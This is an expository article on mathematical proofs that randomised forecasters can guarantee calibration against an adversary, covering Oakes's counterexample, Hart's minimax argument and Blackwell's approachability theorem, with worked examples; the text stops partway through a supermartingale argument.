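# Blackwell approachability and fixed-point arguments in proofs of forecast calibration

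## The forecasting game and what calibration demands

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. One dry day does not show that a 70 percent forecast was wrong, but rain on only 400 of 1,000 days with that forecast would be almost conclusive evidence against the forecasts.

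Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random, even if an adversary picks each day's weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. Others have since proved the result in several ways, using John von Neumann's minimax theorem about two-player games, David Blackwell's approachability theorem about games whose payoffs are lists of numbers, and fixed-point theorems such as L. E. J. Brouwer's. Brouwer's theorem implies that any continuous map from an interval or a disc into itself leaves at least one point unmoved.

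### The game

The game lasts T rounds. In round t, the forecaster announces a probability pₜ that the outcome will be 1 (rain), and at the same moment the adversary picks the outcome yₜ, either 0 or 1. Each player then sees the other's choice before the next round begins.

Whether the forecaster can guarantee calibration depends on what the adversary may know when it chooses the outcome. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) allows it to know the whole history of forecasts and outcomes, as well as the forecaster's procedure, the rule that turns each history into a probability distribution over today's forecasts. The adversary may therefore know that the forecaster will say 70 percent with probability one third and 50 percent with probability two thirds, but not which of the two will be drawn. The forecaster knows the history but not today's outcome.

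Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, call such an adversary adaptive, and contrast it with an oblivious one, which fixes the sequence of outcomes before the first round. A guarantee against adaptive adversaries also holds against oblivious ones, and therefore for any real weather, whatever physical process produces it. Theorems are stated in terms of an adversary so that they need no assumption about how outcomes arise.

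### Residuals, error and score

The definition of calibration is empty if no forecast recurs, so the forecaster chooses from a finite grid of permitted probabilities, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, consider this a mild restriction because many weather forecasters already announce probabilities to one decimal place.

The residual of a round is the outcome minus the forecast, yₜ − pₜ. For each forecast value p, let n(p) be the number of rounds in which the forecaster announced p, and let G(p) be the sum of the residuals in those rounds. G(p) is also the number of rainy days in that group minus the number the forecasts implied, n(p) × p. Then

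calibration error = sum over p of |G(p)|

calibration score = calibration error / T

The calibration score is the average distance between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days that received it, weighted by how often the forecaster used that value.

| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Residual | Running G(0.3) | Running G(0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
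| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.2 |

The calibration error is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, and the calibration score is 0.2. Rain fell on two of the four 30 percent days and on three of the six 70 percent days, so both forecast values were off by 0.2. Adding the residuals without sorting them would hide most of this error, because +0.8 and −1.2 sum to only −0.4 over the ten days. Sorting by forecast value prevents an excess of rain in one group from offsetting a shortage in the other.

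Some authors average the squared distances instead, which gives 0.04 here. Hart (2023), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, notes that the squared version lies between the square of the score and the score, so if either tends to zero, the other does too.

The two running totals can be treated as the coordinates of a point. After ten days the point is at (0.8, −1.2), and dividing by the number of days gives (0.08, −0.12). On a grid of eleven forecast values, the point has eleven coordinates. Each day contributes a vector payoff, which is a list with one entry per forecast value. The entry for that day's forecast is that day's residual, and every other entry is 0. The calibration score is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the average vector payoff, so calibration means that this average ends up close to the origin.

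In this picture, the forecaster chooses which coordinate moves and the adversary chooses the direction. Rain adds 1 − p to the coordinate for p, and a dry day subtracts p. After day 10, a forecast of 30 percent shrinks the error if the next day is dry and enlarges it if the next day is wet, while a forecast of 70 percent does the reverse. Either forecast can therefore increase the error, and the proofs are mostly devoted to overcoming this difficulty.

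The grid also limits how low a calibration score any procedure can guarantee. Suppose rain falls independently each day with probability 0.35 and the grid consists of multiples of 0.1. Every permitted forecast is then at least 0.05 away from the long-run frequency, so the score cannot settle below 0.05. The standard guarantee therefore allows an error of epsilon. A procedure is epsilon-calibrated if its worst-case expected calibration score over all adversaries has a long-run limit of at most epsilon, where the expectation is over the forecaster's random draws. A smaller epsilon requires a finer grid.

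### A score that jumps

The score awkwardly puts forecasts of 69.9 percent and 70 percent in separate groups, so tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly change the error. In an example from Ji and Gu, half the outcomes are 1 and every forecast is exactly one half, so the residuals cancel and the calibration error is zero. Shifting each forecast by a different tiny amount puts every day in its own group, so the residuals no longer cancel and the error rises to the order of T.

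If it rains on the odd-numbered days of a ten-day period, daily forecasts of 0.501, 0.502 and so on up to 0.510 have a calibration error of 5.005 and a score of about 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores zero, even though the two sets of forecasts are too similar for the difference to matter to anyone using them.

The remedy is to test for errors using weights that vary continuously with the forecast. A test function w assigns a weight w(p) to each forecast p, and one examines the sum of w(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ) over all rounds. The ordinary calibration error uses a weight of 1 at a single forecast value and 0 everywhere else. Continuous weights are nearly equal for neighbouring forecasts, so the residuals of those forecasts can offset each other. In the ten-day example, no test function with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1 yields a sum above 0.08. Continuous calibration judges forecasts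 only by continuous test functions. It is a weaker requirement than ordinary calibration, and Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can meet it without randomness.

### Why a decision maker would want calibration

Foster and Hart describe a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city and hears the forecast. Local people may have learned from experience which forecasts call for an umbrella, but the traveller has not. If the forecasts in every city are calibrated, the traveller can use the same rule everywhere, such as unpacking an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 70 percent. A more timid traveller can set the threshold at 20 percent and a hardier one at 99 percent, and neither has to know how the forecast was made.

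The same separation is useful inside a company, where one team forecasts and another decides. Foster and Hart report that a large online retailer had used an uncalibrated forecasting model for years, and the team that placed the orders had learned to buy more than the model suggested. When the retailer replaced the model with a neural network that was calibrated and more accurate, it lost money until the buyers stopped adding to the forecasts.

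Users who know a forecast's bias can correct for it as long as the bias stays the same. But when conditions change, a correction that worked last year may be wrong this year. If a forecaster guarantees calibration on every sequence, users don't have to make these corrections themselves.

Calibration is still a weak requirement, because forecasts can be taken at face value without being informative. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra consider weather that alternates strictly between dry and wet. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who predicts each day correctly. A forecaster who says 10 percent before every dry day and 90 percent before every wet one has a calibration score of 0.1, which is worse than the constant forecaster's score, even though these forecasts are much more useful for planning a picnic.

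### Why deterministic forecasts fail

The question of whether calibration can be guaranteed arose in medicine. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid describes meetings, twice a year from about the early 1970s, between statisticians at University College London and doctors at the Royal College of Physicians. The group wanted to use limited resources for medical tests sensibly, and its discussions turned to probabilistic predictions. Dawid began to wonder when such probabilities bear on what one wants to know.

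In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must assign probability one to his own eventual calibration. A forecaster is coherent if his probabilities all come from a single probability distribution, which he updates as evidence arrives. Dawid found the result troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent one has ruled out that possibility in advance and cannot adjust his forecasts in response to a bad record without becoming incoherent. The conflict would vanish if some distribution produced calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence, but Dawid thought the existence of one "doubtful, although not impossible".

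Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question in one page. In the example, rain falls with probability f(x) whenever the forecast is x, where f(x) = x + 1/2 for x up to one half and f(x) = 1 − x above it. A forecast of 0.3 then brings rain with probability 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 brings it with probability 0.3. Since f(x) never equals x, the frequency of rain differs from the forecast at every value the forecaster keeps using. The function has to jump, as this one does at one half, because a continuous function from [0, 1] into itself must equal its argument somewhere, and the forecaster could announce that value every day.

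Oakes's rule harms some forecasters' calibration more than others'. A forecaster who always says 51 percent sees rain on 49 percent of days and has a score of only 0.02. A blunter rule prevents such a low score by making the outcome 1 exactly when the forecast is below one half. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* credits this rule to Oakes and to a comment by Dawid published alongside Oakes's paper in 1985.

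A deterministic forecaster's next announcement follows from the history, so an adversary who knows the procedure can compute it before choosing the outcome. If the forecast p is below one half, the adversary picks 1 and the residual is 1 − p, which is more than 1/2. If p is one half or more, the adversary picks 0 and the residual is −p, which is at most −1/2. All residuals at a given forecast value therefore have the same sign and cannot cancel, so |G(p)| is at least n(p)/2. Summing over the forecast values gives a calibration error of at least T/2 and a score of at least 1/2 for every T.

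So no deterministic forecaster can guarantee a calibration error below 1/2. Guaranteeing 1/2 takes no skill, since a forecaster can say 50 percent every day and the frequency of rain will always be within 1/2 of that forecast.

Grouping the days more coarsely does not help the forecaster. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, uses only two groups of days in the argument, those with forecasts below one half and those with forecasts of one half or more, and the residuals still have a single sign within each group. The adversary can simulate a deterministic procedure in advance, so it can write down the whole losing sequence before the first day. Belot shows that sequences on which a given deterministic forecaster fails are typical, in the topological sense, among all infinite sequences of outcomes.

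The argument depends on a sharp boundary. Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5 lead to opposite weather, and the errors show up only if the calibration test counts the two forecasts separately. Continuous test functions give them nearly the same weight, so the argument does not rule out continuous calibration.

### What hiding the draw changes

A forecaster who randomises can keep the adversary from knowing the day's forecast, which its rule requires. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each day to choose between 40 and 60 percent. An adversary who could see the toss would make it rain on all the 40 percent days and none of the others, for a score of 0.6. If the adversary must choose the weather without seeing the toss, the frequency of rain will in the long run be nearly the same in both groups of days, whatever its strategy. If that common frequency lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the score is close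 to 0.1.

The coin alone is not enough, because the adversary can make it rain every day and bring the score back up to 0.5. To be calibrated, the forecaster must also change the forecasts it randomises between as errors build up.

The randomly drawn forecast has to stay secret until the outcome is settled. Belot points out that randomising achieves nothing if the adversary sees the forecast first, since the adversary can still make it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. This matters for forecasts of traffic or bank runs, where the people who produce the outcome may have read the forecast, but hardly matters for weather, which does not react to forecasts.

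An adversary who knows the forecaster's distribution can still use it to cause calibration error, even when the draw stays hidden. In V'yugin's construction, the adversary picks 0 when the forecaster is more likely than not to announce a number above one half, and 1 otherwise. If the forecaster's possible announcements are always at least Δ apart, the total residual on one side of one half, divided by the number of rounds, keeps returning to about Δ/4 or more (0.025 for a spacing of 0.1). Moving the grid from round to round does not help unless the spacing also shrinks, so without shrinking the spacing, the guarantee has to allow an error of epsilon.

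Foster and Vohra had written up their positive result in a technical report by 1991. *Biometrika* published it seven years later, after, according to Hart, many desk rejections in which editors wrote that the result "cannot be true". Their disbelief is understandable, because Oakes's one-page impossibility result had been in print since 1985. The two results differ in whether the adversary learns the forecast before or after it picks the outcome.

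## Proving existence by letting the adversary move first

Calibration would be easy if the adversary had to reveal its strategy first, because the forecaster would know each day's probability of rain and could announce it, rounded to the grid. Hart's proof starts from this case and uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that a forecaster who does not know the adversary's strategy can do just as well.

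Hart found the proof in 1995. Foster and Vohra included it in their 1998 paper under the heading "An Argument of Sergiu Hart". Hart posted his own write-up in 2022, and it was published in 2025 in a volume honouring the mathematician David Gale.

### The minimax theorem

The minimax theorem applies to games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation the player might face. A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies, with fixed probabilities. Hart uses the theorem in this form: if, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has a reply with an expected loss of at most v, then the player also has a single mixed strategy with an expected loss of at most v whatever the opponent does.

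The "if" part lets the player choose a different reply to each opposing strategy, while the "then" part requires one strategy that works against all of them. This step is invalid in general. For example, every lock can have a key that opens it without any single key opening them all. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, explains the theorem in terms of who commits first. Knowing the opponent's strategy before choosing one's own is normally an advantage, but not in the games the theorem covers. The theorem requires that players may mix and that each has only finitely many pure strategies.

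Matching pennies shows why mixing, or choosing at random, matters. One player hides a coin heads up or tails up, and the other guesses, losing 1 if the guess is wrong. A guesser who knows the probability of each side names the more likely one and has an expected loss of at most 1/2. But a guesser who doesn't know the probabilities and may not mix can only say "heads" or "tails", and either guess always loses against a hider who always picks the other side. Guessing by a fair coin toss keeps the expected loss at 1/2 whatever the hider does.

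For the other assumption, Holzman uses the "larger number game", in which each player names a positive integer and the larger one wins, with ties going to player 1. Suppose player 2 names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Player 1 can reply with 7 and win with probability 127/128. Against any mixed strategy of player 2, player 1 can make winning almost certain by replying with a large enough number. But no single mixed strategy of player 1 does well against every strategy of player 2, because player 2 can also reply with a number large enough to make winning almost certain.

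For finite games, the theorem has a short geometric proof. If the opponent has n pure strategies, each mixed strategy of the player corresponds to a point whose n coordinates are the expected losses against those pure strategies. These points form a closed, bounded and convex set K (convex means that K contains the segment between any two of its points). Let R be the region in which every coordinate is at most v. If K and R share a point, a mixed strategy corresponding to it has expected loss at most v against every pure strategy, which proves the theorem in this case.

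If K and R have no point in common, a flat boundary separates them, so there are weights for which the weighted sum of the coordinates is larger everywhere in K than anywhere in R. None of the weights can be negative, because R extends without limit in the negative direction of every coordinate, so the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are a mixed strategy for the opponent. The corner of R where every coordinate equals v has a weighted sum of v. Every reply to this mixed strategy therefore has an expected loss above v, which contradicts the "if" part of the theorem.

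In matching pennies, the guesser's two pure strategies give the loss vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and neither lies in the region where both losses are at most 1/2. Mixing the strategies adds the segment between these points, and its midpoint (1/2, 1/2) lies in the region.

### Forecasting as one large game

Hart applies the theorem by treating all T rounds as a single game in which the forecaster's loss is the calibration score at the end. A pure strategy for the forecaster assigns a grid value to every possible history, and a pure strategy for the adversary assigns rain or no rain to every possible history. With a finite grid and a fixed T, both players have finitely many pure strategies. For example, each has eight when there are two grid values and two days.

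A mixed strategy in this game picks a complete plan at random before the first day, whereas the forecaster described earlier randomizes anew each day. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating* (2022), connect the two using a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. Because the players remember everything that has happened, any lottery over complete plans is equivalent to a rule that draws each day's move at random given the history. So a mixed strategy of the adversary amounts to a probability of rain after each history.

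### The reply to a known adversary

Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal parts and let the grid consist of their midpoints, 1/(2N), 3/(2N), ..., (2N − 1)/(2N). Take any mixed strategy of the adversary and suppose the forecaster knows it. On day t the forecaster works out qₜ, the probability of rain given the history, and announces the nearest midpoint pₜ. This reply involves no randomness. Each residual then has two parts:

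yₜ − pₜ = (qₜ − pₜ) + (yₜ − qₜ)

The part qₜ − pₜ comes from rounding and is at most 1/(2N) in absolute value, so rounding adds at most T/(2N) to the calibration error and at most 1/(2N) to the score.

Whatever the history, the noise term yₜ − qₜ has mean zero and variance qₜ(1 − qₜ), which is at most 1/4. The noise terms of different days are uncorrelated, because the later term has mean zero whatever the earlier one was. They may still be dependent, since the adversary can make tomorrow's probability of rain depend on today's weather. Sorting the days by forecast leaves the terms uncorrelated with mean zero, because the forecaster chooses pₜ before seeing yₜ.

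Let Z(p) be the sum of the noise terms on the days with forecast p. For uncorrelated terms with mean zero, the expected square of the sum is the sum of the variances, so the expected value of Z(p)² is at most a quarter of the expected number of such days. Adding over all N forecast values gives

expected value of the sum over p of Z(p)² ≤ T/4

The calibration error depends on the absolute values |Z(p)|, not on their squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of N absolute values is at most N times the sum of their squares. The expected sum of the |Z(p)| is therefore at most √(N × T/4), or half of √(NT). Dividing by T and adding the cost of rounding gives

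expected calibration score ≤ 1/(2N) + ½ √(N/T)

If T is at least N³, then √(N/T) is at most 1/N, and the whole bound is at most 1/N. This holds for every mixed strategy of the adversary, so the hypothesis of the minimax theorem holds with v = 1/N. By the theorem, the forecaster has a single mixed strategy whose expected score is at most 1/N against every adversary.

Setting N close to the cube root of T makes the score of order T^(−1/3) and the calibration error of order T^(2/3).

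### Ten forecasts and a thousand days

With N = 10, the grid is 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. Over 1,000 days, rounding adds at most 0.05 and noise adds at most ½ √(10/1000) = 0.05, so the expected score is at most 0.1.

Suppose the adversary makes it rain with probability 0.62 after a wet day and 0.27 after a dry one. The forecaster says 65 percent after wet days, which are about 415 of the 1,000, and 25 percent after the other 585. Rounding contributes about 12 to the calibration error in each group, and chance typically moves each group's total by about 10 in either direction. The expected score is about 0.03, far below the bound of 0.1, partly because the forecaster uses only two of the ten possible forecasts against this adversary.

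A finer grid reduces the cost of rounding but divides the same days among more groups, which leaves less room for chance to average out within each group. For T = 1,000 the bound changes with the grid as follows:

| Grid values N | Rounding, at most | Noise, at most | Score, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.094 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
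| 100 | 0.005 | 0.158 | 0.163 |

Taking N to be the cube root of T gives a bound of T^(−1/3). The best grid has about (4T)^(1/3) values, which is 16 here, and lowers the bound only to about 0.94 × T^(−1/3).

### Why the adversary's randomness does not help it

In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra attribute such results to the fact that randomising gives the adversary no extra power, because a lottery over probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. If the adversary announced a mixed strategy that no forecaster could cope with, the forecaster could use that strategy to make the forecasts.

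The argument relies only on the fact that someone who knows the true probabilities will probably do well. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni that extends it to other tests. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and, with probability at least 1 − ε, passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some randomised forecaster who knows nothing about the weather also passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the outcomes. The proof again lets the adversary commit first, using a version of the minimax theorem that allows infinitely many strategies. A stricter test of this kind therefore cannot separate experts from forecasters who know only the test.

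### Whether N³ rounds are necessary

The rounding strategy takes on the order of N³ days, so a more careful calculation could improve the constant but not the power. Suppose the adversary makes the probability of rain exactly equal to each of the N midpoints on T/N of the days. Rounding then adds no error, but the number of wet days in each group still differs from its expected value by chance. Together, these differences produce an expected score of about 0.31 × √(N/T). Getting this down to 1/N takes about N³/10 days, a tenth of the number in the proof.

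This limit applies to the rounding strategy, and other ways of replying to a known adversary may need fewer days. Rounding ignores past errors. If it has rained on fewer than 45 percent of the days with a 45 percent forecast, a forecaster who knows that today's probability is 0.55 could say 45 percent again and expect to reduce that error, but rounding always gives 55 percent. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, keep the minimax step but use a reply that accounts for past errors, and obtain an exponent slightly below 2/3.

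No reply can eliminate the error. Ji and Gu note that an adversary who tosses a fair coin every day forces an expected calibration error of order √T. Reaching a score of 1/N therefore takes at least on the order of N² days, even if the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy.

### No usable algorithm

The proof shows that a good strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it. In principle, one could write the game as a table and solve it with standard algorithms, because the best mixed strategies in a finite game of this type are the solutions of a linear program (von Stengel, 1999, *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*).

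The difficulty is the size of the table. By Foster and Vohra's count, a forecaster with N grid values and T days has N^(2^T − 1) pure strategies, because it must choose a forecast after each of 2^T − 1 possible outcome histories. With 10 grid values, there are 10^1023 strategies for 10 days, and for 1,000 days the number of strategies has about 10^301 digits.

Von Stengel describes a more compact method that works with sequences of moves instead of complete plans, so the problem is no larger than the game tree. But with forecasts on a grid of ten values, the tree has 20 branches per day and about 10^1301 paths over 1,000 days. Merging all histories that have the same count of each forecast-outcome pair would still leave about 10^40 cases at the end.

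*Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) treats the minimax step as an existence argument. A forecaster who wants a strategy they can compute does better to choose each day's forecast from the errors accumulated so far, as Foster (1999) does in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*.

### A fixed horizon

The strategy also depends on T, so the forecaster has to know T before the first day. The guarantee covers only the score on day T, and the proof does not specify what to forecast on day T + 1.

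The forecaster can solve the second problem by repeating the N³-day strategy, forgetting the past at the start of each block. By the triangle inequality, the calibration error over several blocks is at most the sum of the errors within them. The expected score is therefore at most 1/N at the end of every block, and the effect of an unfinished block on the score shrinks as the number of days grows. This makes the forecaster epsilon-calibrated with epsilon = 1/N.

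To bring the score down to zero, the forecaster can use a finer grid in each new block, with k grid values and k³ days in block k. After K blocks, about K⁴/4 days have passed and the expected calibration error is at most about K³/3, so the expected score is at most about 4/(3K). Each new block is a shrinking fraction of the total, so the expected score also tends to zero on days partway through a block. Convergence is slower, because K grows only as the fourth root of the number of days.

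## Blackwell's approachability theorem

Hart's proof treats the whole sequence of days as one game because the calibration score is a single number computed at the end. But the score is computed from a list of running totals, which the forecaster can track and correct each day. Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), published 26 years before Dawid's paper on calibration, studied games in which the payoffs are vectors and a player tries to steer the average payoff into a chosen region.

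### Games with vector payoffs

In each round, the player and the opponent simultaneously pick actions a and b, each from a finite set, and the player receives the vector payoff g(a, b). Either side may use a mixed action, which is a probability distribution over its actions. If the player uses the mixed action x and the opponent uses y, the expected vector payoff is g(x, y), the average of g(a, b) weighted by the probability of each pair (a, b).

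The player wants the average vector payoff to converge to a target set S, meaning that the distance from the average to the closest point of S tends to zero. S is approachable if the player can force this whatever the opponent does. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (Perchet, 2013) defines this precisely: for every ε there must be a round N after which the distance stays below ε for good, except with probability at most ε, and the same N must work against every opposing strategy. A set is excludable if the opponent can force the average to stay at least some fixed distance away from it.

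For example, in a version of matching pennies, the hider shows heads or tails, and the guesser cares which side it gets wrong. The payoff is (1, 0) for a missed head, (0, 1) for a missed tail, and (0, 0) for a correct guess. The coordinates of the average payoff are the share of all rounds in which the guesser missed a head and the share in which it missed a tail. The guesser wants both shares to be at most 1/4 in the long run.

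### Why the minimax theorem does not extend

Suppose the hider shows heads with a known probability q and the guesser names heads with probability p. The expected vector payoff is ((1 − p)q, p(1 − q)). Choosing p = q makes both entries q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4, so a guesser who knows the hider's mixed action can bring the expected payoff into the target in a single round.

No single p works against every strategy of the hider. If the hider always shows heads, the guesser needs p to be at least 3/4, and if the hider always shows tails, the guesser needs p to be at most 1/4. When the payoff is a single number, the minimax theorem guarantees that a player with a good enough reply to each of the opponent's mixed actions also has one mixed action that works against all of them. This can fail when the payoff consists of two numbers.

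Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give an even simpler example. The player picks a number x between 0 and 1, the opponent picks y from the same range, the payoff is (x, y), and the target is the diagonal x = y. A player who knows y can match it, but no single x equals every possible y. The payoff can miss the diagonal on either side, and choosing x to rule out a miss on one side leaves a miss on the other side possible.

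Repeating the game helps because the player only has to get the average right. In the diagonal game, the player can copy the opponent's previous move, a strategy described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The two averages then include the same numbers except for the player's first move and the opponent's last, so after n rounds they differ by at most 1/n.

Copying fails in the guessing game because a hider who knows that the guesser copies can show the opposite side every time. The guesser is then always wrong, so its two shares of misses add up to 1, while in the target they add up to at most 1/2. The same happens to any deterministic guesser. The guesser has to randomise and adjust its probabilities to the misses so far.

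### The theorem and its two conditions

Blackwell's theorem concerns target sets that are convex and closed (a closed set includes its own boundary). It also involves half-spaces. A half-space consists of all points on one side of a flat boundary, including the boundary itself, and has the form {z : θ·z ≤ c}, where θ is a list of weights, θ·z is the weighted sum of the entries of z, and c is a number. For a closed convex set S, the following three statements are equivalent:

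- S is approachable.
- Response condition: for every mixed action y of the opponent, the player has a mixed action x with g(x, y) in S.
- Half-space condition: for every half-space H containing S, the player has one mixed action x with g(x, y) in H for every y.

*Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (2026) likens the response-condition version to von Neumann's theorem, since both start from replies to a known opponent. The response condition is usually easier to check, but the half-space condition yields a strategy because it supplies a mixed action that the player can choose without knowing y. Abernethy and colleagues report that Blackwell's main theorem used half-spaces and that the response version was essentially a corollary.

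In the guessing game, the half-spaces to consider have nonnegative weights, w₁ for missed heads and w₂ for missed tails, that sum to 1. (A half-space with a negative weight cannot contain the target, which extends without limit in the negative direction of both entries.) The weighted sum is at most 1/4 everywhere in the target and equals 1/4 at its corner. If the guesser names heads with probability w₁, the expected weighted sum is w₁(1 − w₁) when the hider shows heads and w₂w₁ when it shows tails. Both equal w₁w₂, which is at most 1/4, so this mixed action keeps the expected payoff in the half-space whatever the hider does. The mixed action needed depends on the weights, which is why no single one keeps the expected payoff in the target itself.

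To prove that the response condition implies the half-space condition, take any half-space {z : θ·z ≤ c} that contains S, and consider the zero-sum game in which the player has scalar loss θ·g(a, b). For each mixed action y of the opponent, the player has a mixed reply x that puts g(x, y) in S, so the player's expected loss is at most c. By the minimax theorem, the player then has one mixed action whose expected loss is at most c against every y, which is the half-space condition for this half-space.

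For the converse, suppose the response condition fails, so that for some mixed action y₀ no reply puts the expected payoff in S. Let U be the set of expected payoffs g(x, y₀) that the player can produce against y₀. U is convex, closed, bounded and disjoint from S. A hyperplane therefore separates the two sets, with S in the half-space on one side and U strictly on the other. No mixed action of the player brings the expected payoff against y₀ into the half-space containing S, so the half-space condition fails too.

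Only this second half of the proof needs S to be convex. That half also leads to the restatement in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when every half-space containing it is approachable.

### The strategy

After n rounds, the player chooses its next mixed action as follows:

1. Compute the average vector payoff so far, m.
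2. Find the point π of S that is closest to m. If m is already in S, play anything.
3. Take the half-space of points z with (m − π)·(z − π) ≤ 0. Its boundary passes through π at right angles to the line from π to m, so m lies outside it.
4. Play a mixed action that keeps the expected vector payoff in this half-space against every opposing action.

The half-space in step 3 contains all of S. If a point of S were outside it, the segment from π to that point would lie in S, because S is convex, and points on the segment near π would be closer to m than π is. This contradicts the choice of π as the closest point of S to m. The half-space condition therefore guarantees that the mixed action in step 4 exists.

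In the guessing game, the closest point has any share above 1/4 lowered to 1/4 and any other share unchanged. The weights are the amounts by which the shares exceed 1/4. The guesser names heads with probability equal to the excess for missed heads divided by the sum of the two excesses.

| Share of missed heads | Share of missed tails | Closest point of the target | Probability of guessing heads |
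|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.25, 0.10) | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | (0.20, 0.25) | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | already inside | any |

Suppose the guesser has missed three heads and four tails in ten rounds, as in the third row. The squared distance to the target is 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025. If the hider now shows heads, the guesser is right with probability 0.25, and the expected squared distance after round 11 is about 0.0227. If the hider shows tails, the guesser is right with probability 0.75, and the expected squared distance is about 0.0207. Either choice lowers the expected squared distance, but the actual distance can still rise. If the guesser misses a fifth tail, the squared distance increases to about 0.042.

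### How fast the distance shrinks

Let mₙ be the average after n rounds, πₙ its closest point in S, and δₙ the distance between them. The next average is (n mₙ + gₙ₊₁)/(n + 1), where gₙ₊₁ is the next payoff. Since πₙ belongs to S, the new distance δₙ₊₁ is at most the distance from the new average to πₙ. Squaring that distance and multiplying it out gives

(n + 1)² δₙ₊₁² ≤ n² δₙ² + 2n (mₙ − πₙ)·(gₙ₊₁ − πₙ) + |gₙ₊₁ − πₙ|²

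The player's mixed action makes the expected value of the middle term at most zero, whatever the opponent does. (If mₙ is already in S, then mₙ = πₙ and the term vanishes.) Let κ be the largest possible value of the last term, the squared distance between a payoff and a closest point. The expected value of n² δₙ² then grows by at most κ per round, so after n rounds it is at most nκ. Dividing by n² gives

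expected value of δₙ² ≤ κ/n

and therefore the expected distance is at most √(κ/n).

The argument resembles the variance calculation in Hart's proof. In both cases the squares add up over n rounds, so the total grows like √n and the average shrinks like 1/√n. But here the opponent's actions need not be random noise, because the player's choice of mixed action makes the cross terms zero or negative.

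If no payoff vector is longer than L, then κ is at most 4L², and the bound after T rounds becomes 2L/√T. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) give this form in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*. Perchet notes that the constant halves if the target is the origin. The bound depends on the payoff vectors' length, not their number of entries, which helps when most entries are zero.

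In the guessing game, κ is 17/16, the squared distance between the payoff (1, 0) and the point (0, 1/4). The expected distance is therefore at most 0.033 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0033 after 100,000.

No guesser can make the distance in this game shrink faster than order 1/√n. If the hider tosses a fair coin every round, each guess is wrong with probability 1/2, whatever the guesser does. The overall share of misses then has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and whenever it exceeds 1/2, the average lies outside the target. For large n, these cases alone make the expected distance at least about 0.14/√n. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, likewise describe 1/√T as the rate to expect from approachability games in general. The distance can shrink faster in particular games, such as the diagonal game, where it is of order 1/n.

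### From expectation to almost-sure convergence

Bad rounds can keep recurring even if the expected distance is small in each late round. Suppose the distance in round n is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, independently of the other rounds. Its expected value tends to zero, but since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, the distance almost surely equals 1 infinitely often.

Perchet excludes this with a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value. The squared distance is not quite one, because the recursion lets it rise in expectation by up to κ/(n + 1)² in a round. A slightly simplified version of Perchet's remedy adds an allowance for all the rises still to come:

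Zₙ = δₙ² + κ (1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + ...)

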